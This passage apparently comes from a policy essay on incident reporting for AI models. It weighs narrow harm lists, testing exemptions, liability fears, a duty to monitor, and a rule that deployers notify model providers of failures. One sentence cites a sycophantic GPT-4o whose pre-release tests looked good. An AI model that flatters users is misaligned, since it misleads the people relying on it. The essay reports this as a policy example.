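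To keep the reports manageable, they would begin with a narrow list of harms, review it often and combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. A narrow list is sensible for a regulator with a small staff, but it gives up some of the benefit they claim because it excludes harms that nobody has thought of, which voluntary reports would have to cover. They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That seems a mistake, because reports from use are most valuable for the failures that testing missed. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, looked good.

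Fear of liability is a harder objection. Hennis notes that signatories of the Code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that wording probably wouldn't stop a patient's lawyer from requesting the report. A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they only have to report the ones they find. It therefore has to come with a duty to monitor, as it does for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

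Much of the disagreement is about reports to governments, but the hospital case needs only a smaller rule. It could require any company that confirms a harmful failure in a rented model to tell the model's provider within a few days, and require the provider to warn other customers if it finds the same fault. Regulators would not have to read these notices but could ask to see them after a serious accident.
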